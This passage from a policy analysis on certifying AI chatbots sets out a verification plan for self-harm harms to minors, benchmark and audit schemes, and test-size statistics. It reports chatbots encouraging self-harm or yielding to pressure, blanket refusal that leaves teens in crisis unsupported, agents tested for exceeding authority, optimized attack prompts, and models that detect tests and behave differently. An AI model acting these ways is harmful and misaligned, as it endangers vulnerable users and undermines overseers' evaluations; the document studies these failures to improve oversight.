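An average can also hide harm concentrated among the users in most danger. In Liao and colleagues' tests, harmful behaviors per conversation with Replika rose from 6.0 when the user had suicidal thoughts to 18.0 when the user had a plan, while with GPT-5.5 they fell from 3.0 to 1.3. Because most disclosures are mild, a chatbot could meet an overall limit and still do badly with the few teenagers who are about to act. The example plan should set a separate limit for those users and treat any confirmed reply that supplies a suicide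 method as a reason for corrective action, whatever the average.

### Metrics, baselines and data sources

The main metric is the number of confirmed harmful replies divided by the number of conversations in which a minor discloses self-harm. Counting replies is stricter than counting bad conversations, since five harmful replies in one conversation use up the number allowed for 5,000 conversations. The choice of unit can greatly change how safe a product appears. Claude Sonnet 5 showed at least one harmful behavior in 46.7% of Liao and colleagues' conversations, but five or more instances in only 10%.

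A chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sad would pass this metric. Jafari and colleagues warn that outright refusal can feel invalidating to a user in crisis and may cut off a route to help. The plan therefore needs a second metric for adequate support, such as how often the chatbot directs a teenager to suitable help. In the Singapore tests, companion apps referred users to crisis help 5.4% of the time, compared with 82.9% for general-purpose chatbots.

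Testing a rate this low even once takes thousands of conversations, so an AI model will have to do most of the scoring. If this judge model wrongly flags 1% of safe conversations, it will raise ten false alarms per 1,000, ten times the number of harmful replies the plan allows. Clinicians therefore have to check every flag and a random sample of the conversations the judge passed.

Disagreement among clinicians also affects the result. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), an AI judge's measured miss rate on one safety check fell from 15.4% (2 of 13 cases) to 5.6% (1 of 18) when the researchers switched to the second rater's labels, though the judge itself had not changed. Both percentages are rough because the samples are small. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) reports that an AI judge agreed with individual clinicians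 slightly better (correlation of 0.49) than clinicians agreed with each other (0.41). This supports using AI judges for screening, but it is a weak reason to trust either AI judges or clinicians with a borderline reply on which a certificate depends.

Ohio requires a baseline for each metric, while the Connecticut analysis mentions targets and their data sources but no baseline. A weak baseline can make a poor product look good. When Mock and colleagues told the chatbots that the user was a teenager and instructed them to put safety first, the overall failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%. A company could truthfully advertise a reduction of more than 40%, even though its chatbot's failure rate was still about 25%. The verifier also can't compare those percentages directly with 1 per 1,000, because Mock and colleagues wrote difficult scenarios and counted a failure if it happened in any version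 of a scenario.

A good baseline would apply the same scenarios, judge and counting rule to the new product, the previous version and a few competitors. It still wouldn't show how the teenager would have fared with no chatbot, because the verifier needs data about people to determine that.

| What to measure | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | Simulated conversations in the finished app; clinicians check every flag | Random sample of real conversations in which minors disclose self-harm |
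| Missed disclosures | Scenarios in which the teenager only hints | Clinicians' reading of conversations that the app's detector passed |
| Giving in to pressure | Matched conversations in which the teenager accepts a limit or keeps pushing | Harmful replies by length of conversation |
| Adequate support | Share of disclosures that lead to a suitable referral | The same share in real conversations |
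| Injury | No direct measurement | Incident reports, complaints and follow-up of consenting users |

Real conversations are better evidence for most of these rows, but they are minors' private accounts of self-harm, so the plan has to state who may read them, with whose consent, and how long the verifier keeps them.

### The test and reporting protocol

SAFE-Teen offers a workable design for pre-release tests. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, which the team expanded into 983 versions. An AI model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. When the chatbot offered help or set a limit, the researchers copied the conversation and had the teenager accept in one copy and push back in another. This let them attribute differences between the copies to the teenager's behavior more confidently than if they had compared unrelated conversations.

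Mock and colleagues reached their chatbots through developers' programming interfaces. The example plan would need to change that one thing, because a verifier of a companion app should test the app that teenagers use, as Liao and colleagues did.

Simulated users should vary in risk as well as behavior. Clinicians built ten profiles for *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), with suicide risk ranging from none to immediate. Including users at no risk lets a verifier see whether the chatbot overreacts. The researchers also required every conversation to end with a chatbot reply, so that no chatbot was marked down for a disclosure it had no chance to answer.

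A verification plan should settle in advance how to handle failed responses and judge model refusals. Some chatbots in SAFE-Teen returned blocked, empty or cut-off responses, and the team left about 200 such attempts unscored. That is reasonable for research, but in certification an empty reply to a teenager in crisis might count as a failure. The team's main judge model also refused to process the chatbots' reasoning text, so the researchers used an older model for that part. A verifier that relies on one judge model should name a substitute and test it beforehand.

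Kalkar and colleagues recommend that the verifier record its question, methods and required evidence before testing, and document and justify any later change. The final report should separate these planned tests from anything the verifier explored afterwards. Otherwise a verifier could try ten definitions of a harmful reply and report only the one under which its client passed. Kalkar and colleagues would also allow a finding of "insufficient evidence", so that a company can't escape a bad result by withholding records.

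Clinicians who treat adolescents should define the harm and resolve borderline cases. The 12 clinicians behind SAFE-Teen had a median of nine years' experience. The verifier also needs people skilled at breaking safeguards, a statistician, an engineer who can trace a reply through the product, and someone who understands the law on minors' data. Teenagers should comment on the simulated messages. SAFE-Teen had clinicians judge the messages' realism without input from teenagers, but clinicians may not know how a 14-year-old writes to a chatbot.

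### The evaluation boundary

Every finding needs a written record of its scope, which Kalkar and colleagues call an *evaluation boundary*. It identifies the system's version, components, users and setting, its permitted and excluded uses, other people it may affect, and the data, tools and controls that influence the result. It also lists what the verifier did not examine. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply to a defined service, never to a developer, model family or brand in general.

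For the companion chatbot, the boundary might be English text chat in version 4 of the app, for users in the United States who registered as 13 to 17, with the company's own characters and memory turned on. It might exclude voice calls, user-made characters, and minors who registered as adults. Character.AI hosts tens of millions of user-made characters, so a certificate that omits them may cover little of what a teenager sees. Covering only users who registered as minors also gives the company a reason not to find out how old its other users are.

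The SAFE-Teen results show why such detail is necessary. Adding the instruction about teenage users reduced Claude Opus 5.5's failure rate on acute harm from 26.5% to 10.5%, but reduced Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate only from 51.8% to 48.5%. With the instruction, Muse Spark 1.3 failed 19.8% of the time at its minimal reasoning setting and 11.3% at its extra-high setting. A company that switched to the cheaper setting after certification would be selling a model with the same name but a much higher failure rate.

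A boundary is useful only if someone can tell when the product has crossed it. Liao and colleagues note that companion apps and their underlying models change without public version numbers, so the developer would have to give each configuration an identifier and show it where parents and outside researchers can find it.

### Requirements, monitoring and correction

Ohio applicants must propose requirements for developers and deployers, and ways to find out whether those requirements work. Instructing the chatbot to treat the user as a teenager is a natural requirement, and in SAFE-Teen it reduced failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%. But failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%, and failures to respond to self-harm barely changed. A verifier that only checked that the instruction was present would have missed this. Verifiers should test the product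 with and without each safeguard, and require something else where the safeguard has little effect.

Under Ohio's bill, the company must also tell the verifier about risks and incidents it detects, including risks it knew about before verification and those that arise when it later modifies the model. The verifier must review the company's governance policies, staff training and whistleblower protections, so even a plan for one harm includes some review of how the company is run. For the chatbot, this review is fairly narrow and covers who reads the self-harm reports, who can suspend a feature at the weekend, and whether an employee who finds a bad transcript can report it without losing their job.

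After release, the verifier would draw a random sample of conversations every month and examine all complaints and incident reports. Complaints alone are a poor measure because a teenager who has grown attached to a chatbot may not complain about it. The plan should specify in advance what triggers action. A monthly rate above the limit might require a correction within two weeks, and a single confirmed reply that supplies a method might require the company to suspend the feature immediately.

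Kalkar and colleagues propose that the verifier retest after a correction and check whether it caused new problems. A stricter filter, for example, might block replies that encourage the harm but also cut off teenagers who need to talk. In SAFE-Teen, as outright failures on emotional dependence fell, the share of replies that only partly met the standard rose from 42% to 67%.

### Harm that arrives late

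The procedure works best for a reply that a reader can recognize as harmful from its text alone. Jafari and colleagues point out that consequences in mental health unfold over months and years, and that the same response may help one user and harm another for reasons the evaluator can't see. A friendly reply that looks harmless in a 20-exchange test might, if repeated nightly for ten months, help persuade a lonely teenager to stop confiding in anyone else. Mock and colleagues acknowledge that their conversations do not capture long-term use.

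A verifier could follow consenting users for six months or a year and ask about self-harm, friendships and reliance on the app. Because unhappy teenagers may use companion chatbots more, it would then have to separate the chatbot's effects from problems users already had. Releasing a feature to randomly chosen groups at different times would help, if it were ethical. But by the time the results arrived, the company would probably have replaced the version under study.

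The plan can track early signs, such as secrecy, rising use at night and refusal of outside help, and it can limit the claim to be verified. Tests can support the claim that a system rarely encourages self-harm within a conversation, but showing that it does not increase self-harm among its users requires a long-term study.

### If the harm is help with biological weapons

The steps stay in the same order for biological weapons, but nearly every choice within them changes. A rate per conversation is no longer a sensible limit, because almost nobody asks for help building them, those who do may ask repeatedly, and one success may be enough. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

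The acceptable level would instead describe what a capable attacker can achieve with a given amount of effort. A plan might require that a team of trained biologists and specialists in bypassing safeguards, working for several weeks, get no significant help from the model beyond what public sources provide. The baseline would be the performance of a similar team without the model. Microbiologists, biosecurity specialists and people who know how weapons programs have failed would judge the answers instead of clinicians, because a dangerous-looking answer may omit the step that is hard in practice.

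The test material is dangerous. Kalkar and colleagues propose security checks on verifiers and their staff, and controlled environments, or "data vaults", that restrict copying and retention. The company and the body that oversees verifiers would receive the full findings, and the public would receive a statement of the boundary, result and limitations. These measures are sensible, but they would prevent outsiders from rerunning the test, and the ability to do so is one of the main advantages of a risk-specific claim. A second cleared team could repeat part of the work in private.

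Monitoring also has to change, because a random sample of ordinary conversations would almost never contain a serious attempt. The developer would have to search for suspicious accounts and newly discovered ways around the safeguards. A year without an attack would be weak evidence that the safeguards work, since such attacks are rare anyway. The plan therefore has to count a successful bypass in testing as a failure, even if no one has been injured.

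### Kaminski's criticism

In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, objects to the assumptions behind this kind of procedure. She argues that risk regulation works best on problems that people can quantify and tends to make other harms invisible. She cites the legal scholar Daniel Farber, who noted that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks because it could not quantify the risk. A verifier of companion chatbots faces a milder form of the same temptation, because it can count replies that encourage self-harm far more easily than it can measure a loss of dignity or a friendship that never formed.

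Kaminski also warns that numbers can make political choices look technical. When American regulators had to infer a carcinogen's danger to humans from animal studies, they settled on a factor of one hundred, based more on intuition than science. The limit of 1 harmful reply per 1,000 conversations can be criticized in the same way. Somebody chose it, but few parents will realize that if it appears on page 40 of a verifier's plan, next to correlation coefficients.

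Another objection is that risk regulation usually tries to fix a technology so that people can use it. The example plan addresses how often a companion chatbot may encourage self-harm in a minor, but not whether companies should offer such chatbots to 14-year-olds at all.

A defender of risk-specific plans can answer that a certificate with no numerical limit, such as one that reads "reasonably safe for teenagers", still permits some harmful replies, and nobody can tell how many. Parents, clinicians and legislators can at least dispute a stated limit. Harms that are hard to count at first may also become partly measurable, as emotional dependence did once clinicians had written criteria for it. A legislature can still ban a product outright, although a working certification scheme might make a ban less likely by reassuring people.

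These replies answer the complaint about disguised choices better than the one about invisible harms. Verifiers will still prefer harms they know how to count, and a measure of emotional dependence based on 20 exchanges covers only part of what worries parents. Qualitative evidence, such as interviews with teenagers and their families, would help if the plan allowed it to trigger an investigation.

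The reply about open dispute also depends on the limit being published. Ohio's bill requires the state to publish redacted versions of verifiers' annual reports, which must describe the verifiers' methods. But it does not expressly require anyone to publish the plan, where the limit would appear.

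## Building general-purpose and mixed plans

A verifier that wants to certify a chatbot against more than one named harm can examine how the company manages risk in general, test the chatbot against a long list of hazards, or require someone to keep looking for hazards that nobody has listed. All three broaden the certificate, but they provide very different evidence about what the chatbot will do.

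### Certifying the company's processes

ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard published in December 2023, is the usual basis for certifying processes. According to CEPA, a think tank that covers technology policy, it requires companies to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM, Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business hold certificates, though some cover only parts of their AI operations.

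Private certification bodies, not ISO, conduct the audits, and another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for them. According to a summary from iTeh, a standards distributor, these include rules on auditors' competence, impartiality, conflicts of interest and how to define a certificate's scope. Britain's accreditation body approved its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, the British Standards Institution (BSI), in January 2026. Management-system certificates follow a three-year cycle, and European Accreditation's *Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* (2026) requires even a one-year certificate to show dates that fit that cycle. Three years would be far too long for a test result on a chatbot that changes every month, but a company's processes may stay the same through many versions.

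Suppose an auditor visits the maker of a companion chatbot. The company has identified self-harm as a risk, put a named manager in charge of it, decided to tolerate one harmful reply in every 50 disclosures, and recorded that it stays within that limit. The auditor may find nothing wrong. The standard does not specify the metrics that would show whether a model's risk is acceptable, as MLCommons (2026) points out. MLCommons is an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks and offers such metrics, so it has an interest in saying this. The certificate is evidence that the company has a way of noticing and correcting problems, but it is very weak evidence about the rate of harmful replies. A later section covers studies of older management standards, which give some idea of whether certified organizations do less harm.

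The European Union is tying a similar standard to legal duties. In July 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published a standard on how providers of high-risk AI systems organize and document their quality controls. High-risk systems include hiring tools but probably not ordinary companion chatbots. Once the European Commission formally recognizes the standard, a provider that follows it will be presumed to comply with the matching requirements of the AI Act. For most high-risk uses, the Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself. CEPA notes that the European standard addresses specific legal obligations, while ISO/IEC 42001 concerns the management of AI in general. A buyer should therefore learn more from a pass under the European standard about how a company controls a particular product, but would still not learn the product's error rate.

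### Testing a list of hazards

MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark tests a chatbot's replies in twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, self-harm, privacy, defamation and unqualified professional advice (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). MLCommons sends the chatbot prompts designed to draw out bad replies, and a group of AI models judges whether each reply violates a written standard. The official test uses 12,000 private prompts per language, and developers can practice on another 12,000 public ones.

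The chatbot's score is the percentage of its replies that violate the standard. MLCommons turns this score into a grade by dividing it by the score of a reference system, derived from the two best-performing small models with openly available weights. A chatbot is graded "Good" if its violation rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of the reference system. "Excellent" requires a violation rate of no more than 0.1%, regardless of the reference system's score.

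The scale in MLCommons' *GPT-4o mini (API)* implies that a chatbot earns a "Good" grade on self-harm if between 7.5% and 22.4% of its replies violate the standard. The prompts are meant to provoke violations and the judging models tend to call safe replies unsafe, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. The scale allows up to 36.6% violations for a "Good" on weapons of mass destruction but only 16.7% on hate, because the limits depend on how well small open models handle each category, not on how much harm a bad reply could do.

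Covering twelve hazards also limits how carefully MLCommons can test each one. The benchmark sends one prompt and scores one reply, so it cannot detect chatbots that give in after twenty exchanges, as some did in SAFE-Teen. Ghosh and colleagues report that MLCommons commissioned psychiatrists at Stanford to label self-harm replies because an average annotator may miss unacceptable ones. Version 1.0 does not include that work. The benchmark also does not test how well models resist expert attackers. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of optimization.

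MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* says that its tests have only "negative predictive power". A bad result reveals a weakness, while a good one means only that these prompts did not find a critical weakness. Each result also applies only to the configuration tested. In the English-language results, Mistral Large 24.11 earned "Fair" alone and "Good" with an output filter. MLCommons requires anyone who advertises a result to keep the same model weights, hidden instructions and safety features, so a companion app that adds its own character instructions to a tested model counts as untested.

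AILuminate is a benchmark that may become the basis of a certification scheme. In February 2026 MLCommons announced an assurance program with a planned risk label for non-specialist buyers. The program's backers include Google and Microsoft, which make some of the models graded on AILuminate.

### Auditing controls and testing them: AIUC-1

AIUC-1 combines a list of risks with an audit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025 for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as paying refunds with little supervision. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* counts more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, says that accredited outside auditors assess the controls,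 while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate.

The submission's example is an agent that might pay an unauthorized refund. The company shows which payment tools the agent may use, its transaction limits and where it logs transactions. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. This is close to a risk-specific plan, and it provides much better evidence than a process audit because the tester has tried to cause the harm.

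*Third-party testing for hallucinations*, on myctrl.tools, describes a mandatory control that requires outside experts to test an AI agent for made-up answers at least every three months. The evidence is a report of the results, backed by records of the testers' qualifications and methods. A buyer would have to read the report to learn how often the agent invented an answer. Zeltser warns that in the safety and society domains, where much depends on judgment, documentation alone can satisfy a requirement.

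CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists quarterly tests for harmful outputs such as distressed or angry replies, high-risk advice, offensive content, bias and deception. Companies must also commission tests of any other high-risk outputs in their risk taxonomy. This is a sensible way to extend a fixed list, but it depends on how candidly companies describe their risks in the taxonomy.

The larger problem is that AIUC wrote the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Sigman (2026), who works for the scheme's first accredited auditor, reports in *What is AIUC-1?* that AIUC also helps customers close gaps before it tests them. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they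 certified bad agents. Their reply is fairly convincing for unauthorized refunds, which lead to insurance claims, but less so for harms that rarely do, such as a user's growing isolation.

A pass shows that outsiders examined a set of controls and attacked a particular agent, within a scope the vendor chose. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises more, saying the certificate helps companies show that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough" for real use. But AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety, and that the institution using the agent must decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

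### How an overall grade hides a failure

Suppose a chatbot passes 99.9% of the tests in eleven hazard categories and 90% in the twelfth, self-harm. If every category has 1,000 tests, the chatbot fails 100 tests in self-harm and 11 in the other categories combined. About nine-tenths of its failures concern self-harm, but its average pass rate of 99.1% still looks excellent.

If the verifier adds twelve more categories and the chatbot passes 99.9% of the tests in each, its average rises to 99.5%, but it still fails one self-harm test in ten. A company could therefore improve its overall result by asking the verifier to add categories in which its product already does well.

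A verifier could instead report the lowest category score, or set a separate threshold for each category. The three rules can favor three different products, as these invented results show:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm tests passed | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Tests passed in each of eleven other categories | 99.9% | 99% | 98% |
| Average | **99.1%** | 99.0% | 98.2% |
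| Minimum | 90% | **99%** | 98% |
| Thresholds of 99.5% for self-harm and 95% elsewhere | Fail | Fail | **Pass** |

Chatbot A has the highest average score, even though it is the worst of the three for a suicidal teenager. Ranking by the lowest category score instead puts Chatbot B first. This rule has the advantage that a company cannot raise its minimum by adding easy categories, but it treats a weakness on copyright as seriously as the same weakness on self-harm.

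Thresholds can reflect how serious each harm is, so they are the best of the three rules for a certificate. Someone has to choose them carefully, because 95% would be far too low for a category such as biological weapons. Separate thresholds also give an acceptable product more chances to fail by bad luck. If each of twelve independent tests wrongly fails an acceptable product 5% of the time, the product has a 46% chance of failing at least one. The verifier can reduce this problem with more testing, and the next section discusses the cost.

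Real results can also change with the rule. Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) reports average scores of 0.93 for GPT-5 and 0.90 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, where 1 is the maximum. On content safety alone, Claude scored 0.88, GPT-5 scored 0.83, and Alibaba's Qwen3, which averaged only 0.79, scored 0.81. If a certificate required at least 0.85 in every category, GPT-5 would fail on content safety and Claude would fail on system and operational risks, where it scored 0.81.

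AILuminate's overall grade pools the replies from all twelve hazard categories, so categories with more prompts count for more. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, so a careful reader can still find a weak category. Overall grades for companies have a similar problem. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades AI companies in six domains as well as overall. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic received a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety, which covers work on keeping control of increasingly capable AI. An average lets the higher grade partly offset the lower one, even though good communication does not make up for poor control of a dangerous system.

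### Requiring a search for other risks

No list of risks is complete, so a plan can also require the developer to search for risks that are not on it. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI combines a short list with such a search. According to its chairs' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Safety and Security chapter offers providers of the most advanced models one way to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The Code does not lead to a certificate, but a certification scheme could borrow its design.

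The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) specifies four systemic risks that signatories must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also list other possible systemic risks. According to Validaitor, an AI testing company, they do this by starting from broad types of harm, such as those to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and drawing on sources such as market analyses.

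The developer then estimates the likelihood and severity of each risk, decides whether it is acceptable, and adds safeguards if it is not. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that the developer must repeat these steps until every identified risk is acceptable. The Code therefore applies a threshold to each risk, so excellent protection against biological weapons would not make up for an unacceptable risk that the model helps people attack power stations.

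The developer does most of this work itself, with some outside checks. According to the law firm BCLP, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a report on its risks and safeguards before release. It must also report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. Independent evaluators must test the model too, but the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions. A developer may skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Under both exemptions, new risks are the most likely to be missed. A finding of similar safety depends partly on benchmarks, which mostly measure harms already listed, and a new risk is likely to have few qualified evaluators.

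The scheme may also reward careless searching, because a developer has to meet a threshold for each risk it finds. The verifier therefore has to judge how well the developer searched as well as what it found. It could check who took part, whether they spoke to users and outside critics, and why they dismissed each risk that they left out. It could plant a flaw in a test version and see whether the team finds it. A year later, it could compare the list of risks with the incidents that occurred. The scheme could also give a developer time to fix a risk that it has found and reported, provided that the danger is not immediate, so that finding a risk does not mean failing at once.

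Even a thorough search provides little evidence about the risks it missed, but it raises the chance that someone notices a problem, such as dangerous dieting advice, before hundreds of teenagers have received it.

### A common core with risk modules

The most practical mixed plan has a *core* of checks that every product must pass, plus a *module* for each named harm. The core covers whatever all the modules depend on. For a companion chatbot, that would include:

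- security, so that an attacker cannot change the model or read teenagers' conversations;
- logging, so that the verifier can reconstruct what the chatbot did;
- incident reporting, with one channel for complaints and a deadline for acting on them;
- independence, meaning that the verifier has no stake in the result and the company cannot choose which records it sees.

HITRUST already sells something similar when a company adds the AI security certification to a general security assessment.

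A shared core saves a lot of repetition. Whether a verifier is counting self-harm replies or privacy leaks, it needs to know which version of the chatbot is running, and it can establish that once. The core could draw on two recommendations in AIUC's submission. The first is to keep records of inputs, outputs, tool use, human approvals and consequences rather than rely on a model's account of its own reasoning, which may not match what the model did. The second is a common way to classify incidents and near misses. If companies adopted one, a verifier could compare two chatbots' records without first working out what each company meant by an "incident".

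Each module would contain a full plan like the one in the self-harm example, with its own definition, acceptable level, tests and experts. Clinicians would run the self-harm module, and dietitians would help with the one on eating. The company would have to pass the core and could not use a good result in one module to offset a bad one in another.

When a company changes its product, AIUC recommends mapping the change to the risks, controls and tests it affects, then reassessing only those. If the chatbot maker adds voice calls, the verifier might rerun the self-harm and privacy modules but not the copyright module. A change to the underlying model would probably require rerunning all the modules, because nobody can confidently say which behaviors stayed the same.

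Testing harms separately can miss conflicts between safeguards. If the company passes its self-harm module by sending worrying conversations to outside reviewers, it creates a new way for private conversations to leak. The verifier should run every module on the same final version of the system and check whether each new safeguard has weakened another.

The certificate should list the modules the product passed and the important ones it did not take. Otherwise a company could take six easy modules, skip the one on self-harm, and still appear to have tested its product thoroughly. A regulator could prevent this by requiring certain modules for a market segment, such as the self-harm module for any companion chatbot that accepts minors. The core certificate's name should also reflect its limited scope, because parents will read "core safety certificate" as a statement about the whole product,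 even though it may only mean that the company keeps good logs.

This design would work fairly well under Ohio's bill. The attorney general could assess the shared core of an application once and then approve or reject the application for each risk. The open-ended search belongs in that core, and a harm that it finds often enough could become its own module. But somebody would still have to write the module and persuade the state that its measurements work, so new harms would have no threshold for a while.

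### The case for broad, tiered certification

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, July 2026), written for the Digital Trust Council, calls for certification to cover much more than named harms. It argues that a company that invests in safety cannot prove it to buyers, who then discount every company's promises. The economist George Akerlof described the same problem in the used-car market, where buyers who cannot recognize a good car will not pay extra for one. Disclosure alone does not solve the problem, because revealing weaknesses to competitors and potential plaintiffs puts an honest company at a disadvantage to a secretive one.

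They also argue that current schemes assess models more than deployed products, and harms more than benefits. They scored ten schemes and found that none required evidence that an AI system was helping the people it served. They propose that independent certifiers award certification in tiers. The lowest tier would rely on evidence that many responsible organizations already produce, and higher tiers would require increasingly strong evidence of good outcomes. One model is LEED, the rating system for green buildings, which awards four levels of certification without requiring a perfect score on every criterion. Another is SOC 2, a voluntary security audit that became practically compulsory once large customers insisted on it.

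The argument about buyers is plausible, but some evidence counts against it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues rate ISO/IEC 42001 "None" for market signaling, while CEPA calls it AI's first global trust mark. CEPA is probably closer to the truth, since many large AI companies have obtained the certificate. If corporate customers already accept a certificate for good processes, one that covers outcomes and is harder to earn will have to compete with it.

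Papakonstantinou and colleagues also cite Connecticut's HB 5222, which the governor signed in June 2026, as early evidence that policymakers see the need for certification. But applicants to the law's pilot must name harms and propose an acceptable level for each. The law therefore supports independent verification in general, and it supports risk-specific plans at least as much as broad ones.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues reject the common objection that nobody has the means to measure enough for broad certification. They argue that leading AI developers already produce test results, monitoring logs, incident records and governance documents, which certifiers would mainly have to standardize and verify. Tiers would keep the cost in proportion to a company's ambitions, and certifiers would raise the requirements as measurement improved.

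This reply works for the bottom tier. A certifier could check incident records and existing test results, much as auditors for ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 do. But earlier in the paper, Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that this evidence is inadequate. Standardizing the paperwork would not fix the problems they describe: current tests focus on models instead of products, advanced models can increasingly detect a test and behave differently, and monitoring after release is largely absent.

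The reply also generalizes from the leading developers to everyone else. A small company that builds a companion app on another company's model may have few test results and no useful monitoring. Even among the leaders, comparing products would require new work. If one company tests short conversations with adults and another tests long ones with teenagers, a certifier has to run the same test on both products, because putting the existing results in the same format does not make them comparable.

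The objection is strongest for the higher tiers. Papakonstantinou and colleagues acknowledge that no mature, widely used set of metrics exists for the benefits of AI. To show that a companion chatbot reduces loneliness, a company would have to compare the chatbot's users with similar non-users, probably for months, and its logs don't contain that comparison group. So the reply shows that a broad certificate is feasible if its lowest tier repeats what existing schemes do, but not that anyone could soon award the higher tiers, which would distinguish it from those schemes.

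Partial credit could also bring back the problem with averages, because a chatbot's points for transparency and accessibility might offset poor results on self-harm. LEED limits this by making some requirements compulsory, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues likewise want a "risk floor" beneath their tiers. That floor would need a separate threshold for each serious harm, so their general-purpose certificate would depend on risk-specific ones. Certifiers could then use evidence of benefit to distinguish among products that had passed, and a chatbot's popularity with most users would not offset harmful responses to the few in danger.

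## How much testing one risk needs, and how much many risks need

If a certificate sets a separate threshold for each serious harm, the verifier has to gather evidence for each one. Low thresholds require many tests, because a chatbot that exceeds the example plan's limit of 1 harmful reply per 1,000 disclosures could still pass hundreds of tests in a row.

### The bound for one harm

Suppose a chatbot gives at least one harmful reply in a fraction *p* of test conversations. Counting conversations is simpler than counting replies, because several harmful replies in one conversation often have the same cause. The probability of no harmful replies is 1 − *p* in one conversation and (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> across *n* independent conversations.

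After *n* clean conversations, the verifier wants to know how high *p* could be without making this perfect record a fluke. By convention, a fluke is a result with less than a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

The verifier can then state with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below the limit. At most 5% of chatbots whose true rate is at or above the limit would pass the test. The 95% is not the chance that this chatbot is safe enough, because that chance also depends on how safe such chatbots usually are.

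Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n*. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact numbers as 29 clean tests for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. So the example plan needs about 3,000 clean conversations in which a simulated minor discloses self-harm.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same formula to eight published test suites. The largest had 2,100 prompts, so even a perfect score on it could not show that a model's failure rate was below 0.1%. On StrongREJECT, a suite of 313 prompts, a model that fails 0.1% of the time would get a perfect score 73% of the time.

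Requiring zero failures can also reject good products. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would complete 2,995 tests without a failure only 22% of the time. The verifier can allow some failures if it runs more tests. About 4,740 tests with one failure support the same claim, as do about 19,400 with twelve, and this chatbot would pass the 19,400-test version about 82% of the time. The verifier has to choose the number of tests in advance, because otherwise it could keep testing until the results looked good. Three thousand tests is therefore a minimum, and a fair test of a reasonably safe product may need several times as many.

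### Spreading the tests over twelve harms

If the verifier divides 3,000 tests equally among twelve harms, each harm gets 250. Passing all 250 puts an upper bound of about 1.2% on the failure rate for that harm, compared with 0.1% if all 3,000 tests covered one harm. By Kaur's figures, a chatbot that fails 0.1% of the time would pass all 250 tests 78% of the time, and one that fails 1% of the time would pass them all 8% of the time.

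Even the 1.2% figure is too low if all twelve bounds must hold together. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 46%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted 5% equally among the twelve bounds, which leaves about 0.42% for each. The chance of at least one error can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays at or below 5% whether or not the errors are independent. With 250 tests, replacing 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/12 raises each bound from 1.2% to about 2.2%.

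To bound all twelve harms jointly at 0.1%, the verifier needs about 5,480 clean tests for each harm, or about 65,700 in all. The total is 22 times the number for one harm because there are twelve harms to test and the stricter confidence requirement means each needs about 1.8 times as many tests.

A certificate that requires the product to pass on all twelve harms does not need the correction. A chatbot can earn it wrongly only by passing the tests for a harm on which it exceeds the limit, and with 2,995 tests per harm, the chance of that is at most 5%. The twelve harms then need about 36,000 tests in total. The correction matters for a modular certificate that lists whichever harms the product passed, because each module is another chance for a false entry.

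But the all-or-nothing rule makes a zero-failure standard even harsher. A chatbot with a failure rate of 0.01% on every harm, which is a tenth of the limit, has a 97% chance of at least one failure in 36,000 tests. The verifier would have to allow a few failures per harm and run more tests to compensate.

### When tests can do double duty

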